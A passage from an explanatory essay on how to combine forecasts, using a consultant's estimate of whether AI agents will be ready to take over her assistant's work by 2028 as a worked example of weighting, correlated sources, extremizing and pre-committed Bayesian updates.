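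With that weight, the combined forecast has a typical error of 10.0 points, compared with 10.4 for equal weights. But if the estimated correlation is 0.9 instead of 0.8, the formula gives the better source a weight of 1.29 and the other −0.29. A handful of past forecasts is too few to distinguish 0.8 from 0.9, so a bad estimate could easily increase the consultant's error by more than a good one would reduce it.

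Weights fitted to past performance can also become outdated if the process being forecast changes suddenly, which *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) lists as one reason that fitted weights perform worse than expected. Agent capabilities probably changed this way at least once, when reasoning models appeared in 2024. Weights fitted to earlier years might have favoured whichever source was most accurate when progress was slower.

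Fitted weights can work when there is enough data. The method that came second in the competition with 100,000 series learned its weights from all of them, using 42 features of each. The consultant has no comparable record, because a year of AI forecasts may provide little more than one or two independent tests, as the AI Digest survey showed.

With limited data, Wang and colleagues recommend either equal weights or weights that ignore the correlations between errors. In a backtest by Pimpale and colleagues, the best two methods for forecasting benchmark scores had typical errors of 0.082 and 0.095. Weighting each method by the inverse of its squared error, which ignores correlations, gives weights of 57% and 43%. If the two methods predicted scores of 60% and 70% respectively, the combined forecast would be 64.3% with these weights and 65% with equal weights.

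That small difference is typical. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) finds that two sets of weights must be surprisingly far apart before their combined forecasts differ meaningfully, because uncertainty in the forecasts easily outweighs the effect of the weights. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) suggests that equal performance is a plausible default assumption when it is unclear which source is better.

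The consultant's weights are therefore a judgement that the research gives her little support for. She should at least report what equal weights would have given:

| Weights for trend, panel and scenarios | Linear pooling | Log-odds pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 60.5% | 61.5% |
| Equal | 55.0% | 55.8% |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 50.0% | 50.4% |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 69.0% | 69.8% |

Even large changes in the weights leave her forecast between 50% and 70%. Changing the question can matter more. If she required 95% success instead of 80%, only one of her four trend dates would fall before the deadline, and the trend's figure would drop from 75% to 25%. That would cut the pooled forecast to 35.5%, before any change in the figures from her panel or scenarios.

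### Experts have seen the trend too

Agreement between three sources is persuasive only if they could easily have disagreed. Sarma and colleagues describe expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power as "independent" approaches, and argue that the signal is stronger because all three have moved towards earlier dates for AGI. They add that the methods share significant limitations. The methods also share evidence, since survey respondents and market traders have probably both seen METR's chart.

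Sometimes the forecasting question itself makes two sources overlap. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was shown METR's latest value when it was asked to forecast METR's measure, so treating the panel's answer as a separate check on METR's trend counts the same measurements twice.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* uses a coin example to show that the right way to combine forecasts depends on whether the experts share evidence. The coin's bias is unknown, and every bias is equally likely. Two experts each see one flip come up heads, and each concludes that the next flip has a two-thirds chance of being heads. The combined forecast should also be two-thirds if they saw the same flip, but three-quarters if they saw different flips, because together they have then seen two heads. The experts report the same numbers in both cases, so no formula that uses only those numbers can be right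 both times.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, show that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as some smaller number of independent ones. The formula used earlier for related benchmark questions gives a rough figure. If the errors of the consultant's three sources have an average correlation of 0.8, and the sources are equally accurate, they are worth:

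3 / (1 + 2 × 0.8) ≈ 1.15 independent sources

Suppose each source's forecast date has a typical error of 12 months. Averaging three independent sources would cut the error to about 7 months, but averaging three whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 would cut it only to about 11. Adding more sources with that correlation barely helps, because any number of them is equivalent to fewer than 1.25 independent ones. Two sources with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 1.67, so a forecaster would gain more from adding one quite different source than from adding a dozen more experts who follow the same benchmarks.

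The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption, and nobody has measured it for forecasts like hers. But her sources plainly overlap a lot, so she shouldn't treat their agreement as extra confirmation.

It also means that she shouldn't extremize. Extremizing means pushing a pooled forecast away from the starting probability, to allow for sources that hold different evidence pointing the same way. For example, multiplying her pooled log-odds by 1.5 would turn her 61.5% into 67%. Extremizing has improved some collections of forecasts, but according to *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs little or none, probably because the members already share most of what they know.

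*Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995) calls for ways of training experts that leave their opinions relatively independent. The consultant can't train her panel, but she can reduce the overlap by asking its members only about what the trend leaves out, such as whether travel sites will block agents. She can then use their answers to adjust the trend forecast instead of treating them as a second forecast. Suppose they describe signs of blocking that are half as likely if agents will be ready as if they won't. The trend's odds of 3 to 1 that agents will be ready then become 1.5 to 1, or 60%.

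### Where would better evidence help most?

With her current figures, and if the five categories are independent, the chance that all of them will be ready is 16%. She recalculates it with different values for the two least certain categories:

| Change | Chance that all five are ready | Expected share of hours covered |
|---|---|---|
| Current figures | 16% | 76% |
| Websites and apps at 0.40, the scenarios' figure | 10% | 73% |
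| Websites and apps at 0.75, the trend's figure | 19% | 78% |
| Correspondence at 0.6 instead of 0.4 | 23% | 79% |

Switching from her most pessimistic source for websites to her most optimistic one raises the chance of complete readiness by 9 points. Adding 20 points to correspondence raises it by almost as much. Because the forecast multiplies the figures together, a given increase matters most for the lowest figure. Ten extra points for correspondence add 3.9 points to that chance, compared with 2.6 for websites.

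The argument is stronger if the categories always become ready in the same order, with correspondence last. The chance that all five are ready then equals the chance that correspondence is ready. It stays at 40% whether websites have a 40% or 75% chance of being ready, and rises to 60% if the chance for correspondence rises to 60%.

She has spent most of her effort so far on websites, because she has the most data on them. For correspondence she has three opinions and no benchmark. Her time would be better spent letting an agent handle her emails with one friendly supplier for a month and noting each promise it forgets. One month with one supplier wouldn't prove much, but it would give her evidence that none of her current sources provides.

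If she cares about hours instead of complete readiness, the two categories matter equally, since each takes up 15% of her time. Finding information takes up 30%, so an error there would lose her more hours, but she already has good reason to believe that agents can do it.

### A rule for new evidence

A forecast for the end of 2028 will need revising several times. Sarma and colleagues recommend setting concrete triggers for reassessment. For example, they would reassess any plan that assumes slow progress if AI systems completed software projects of several weeks on their own. They also think annual reviews would be too slow if transformative systems could arrive in the late 2020s. The Forecasting Research Institute's year-end forecasts were nearly out of date before its spring survey closed.

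The consultant sets two dates for a full revision in 2027, 1 April and 1 October. She also writes down in advance how much each of the early signs from her scenarios should change the forecast. For each sign, she estimates how likely it is if agents will be ready by the end of 2028, and how likely it is if they won't:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the sign if ready / chance of the sign if not ready)

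Her current 60% is odds of 1.5 to 1.

| Sign | Chance if ready | Chance if not ready | Forecast if it appears | Forecast if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent handles at least 8 of 10 changed bookings in spring 2027 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 78% | 39% |
| An agent fully completes 70% of OSWorld 2.0 before October 2027 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 82% | 43% |
| At least two of the largest AI companies cut planned spending on data centres during 2027 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 38% | 64% |

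She can check each row by averaging its two possible results, weighted by how likely each one is. She gives an agent a 54% chance of passing the booking trial (0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.30). The weighted average is then 0.54 × 78% + 0.46 × 39%, or about 60%, which matches her current forecast. If the average were higher, she would already have a reason to raise her forecast.

Writing the rule in advance protects her from explaining away bad news. By spring 2027 she may have grown fond of her assistant, or tired of paying wages. But she has already committed to lowering the forecast to 39% if an agent fails the booking trial, however good the latest launch demonstration looks.

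The rule also needs to prevent double counting. An agent that adapts well to changed bookings will probably do well on OSWorld 2.0 too, so if both signs appear, multiplying the odds by both ratios would put her forecast at 91%, which is too high. She instead applies the stronger sign in full and counts only half the log-odds of the weaker one, a fraction she guessed, which gives 87%. She also keeps any result used this way out of the trend until the next full revision, when she will refit everything from the original data and drop the adjustment.

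She can't use the rule if OSWorld's maintainers change the tasks or the main travel sites ban agents, because the chances in her table would no longer apply. She would then have to start again from step 1.

### One number or several?

Pooling hides how much the sources disagree. A pooled forecast of 60% could come from three sources that all give 60%, or from a weighted average of 75%, 50% and 40%. In the second case, finding out why the sources differ may be more useful than the average.

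The consultant can partly explain the 35-point gap between her trend and scenario forecasts. In her trend calculation, she gives equal weight to the four-month and six-month doubling times and none to a slowdown. If she weights her scenarios the same way, half on fast and half on central, they give 62.5% instead of 40%. So about 22 points of the gap come from allowing for slower progress. The other 12 or so come from allowing for obstacles, such as blocked websites, that could stop an agent even if progress is fast. She can check for blocked websites this afternoon by sending an agent to the sites she uses, but she has to wait to find out how fast progress will be.

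Sarma and colleagues make a similar case for governments. They argue that structured disagreement matters more than consensus, because decision-makers need to know whether experts differ about facts, theories or values. They recommend that planners use forecasts to describe situations worth preparing for, just as defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew consider imprecise probabilities as another alternative to a single probability. These would let the consultant state a range such as 40% to 75% without narrowing it to a single figure.

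The opposing view is that the sources should be combined because people eventually have to act. Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, holds that decisions should rest on all the available information, so distributions from experts and models should be combined into one. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* describes a meteorologist whose weather models give a 10%, 25% and 70% chance that a hurricane will hit Miami. The governor has to decide whether to evacuate the city. With equal weights, linear pooling gives 35% and log-odds pooling gives 31%. If the meteorologist reported only the three separate figures, the governor would have to combine them while knowing less about weather models.

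The consultant needs to combine her sources into one number only when they would lead her to different decisions. Suppose she can pay for the right to cut her assistant's hours on bookings in the second year, and would save $1,000 by using it if agents are ready. At a price of $300, the right is worth buying if the chance that agents will be ready is above 30%. All three of her sources put the chance above that, so she can buy the right without combining them. At $450, the chance has to be above 45%, and her trend and her panel are above that figure while her scenarios are below it. Even if she refused to choose weights, she would still have to buy the right or turn it down, and turning it down would mean relying on the scenarios over the other two sources. She is better off stating her weights and writing the three original figures next to the result, so that she can see later which of them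 were inaccurate.
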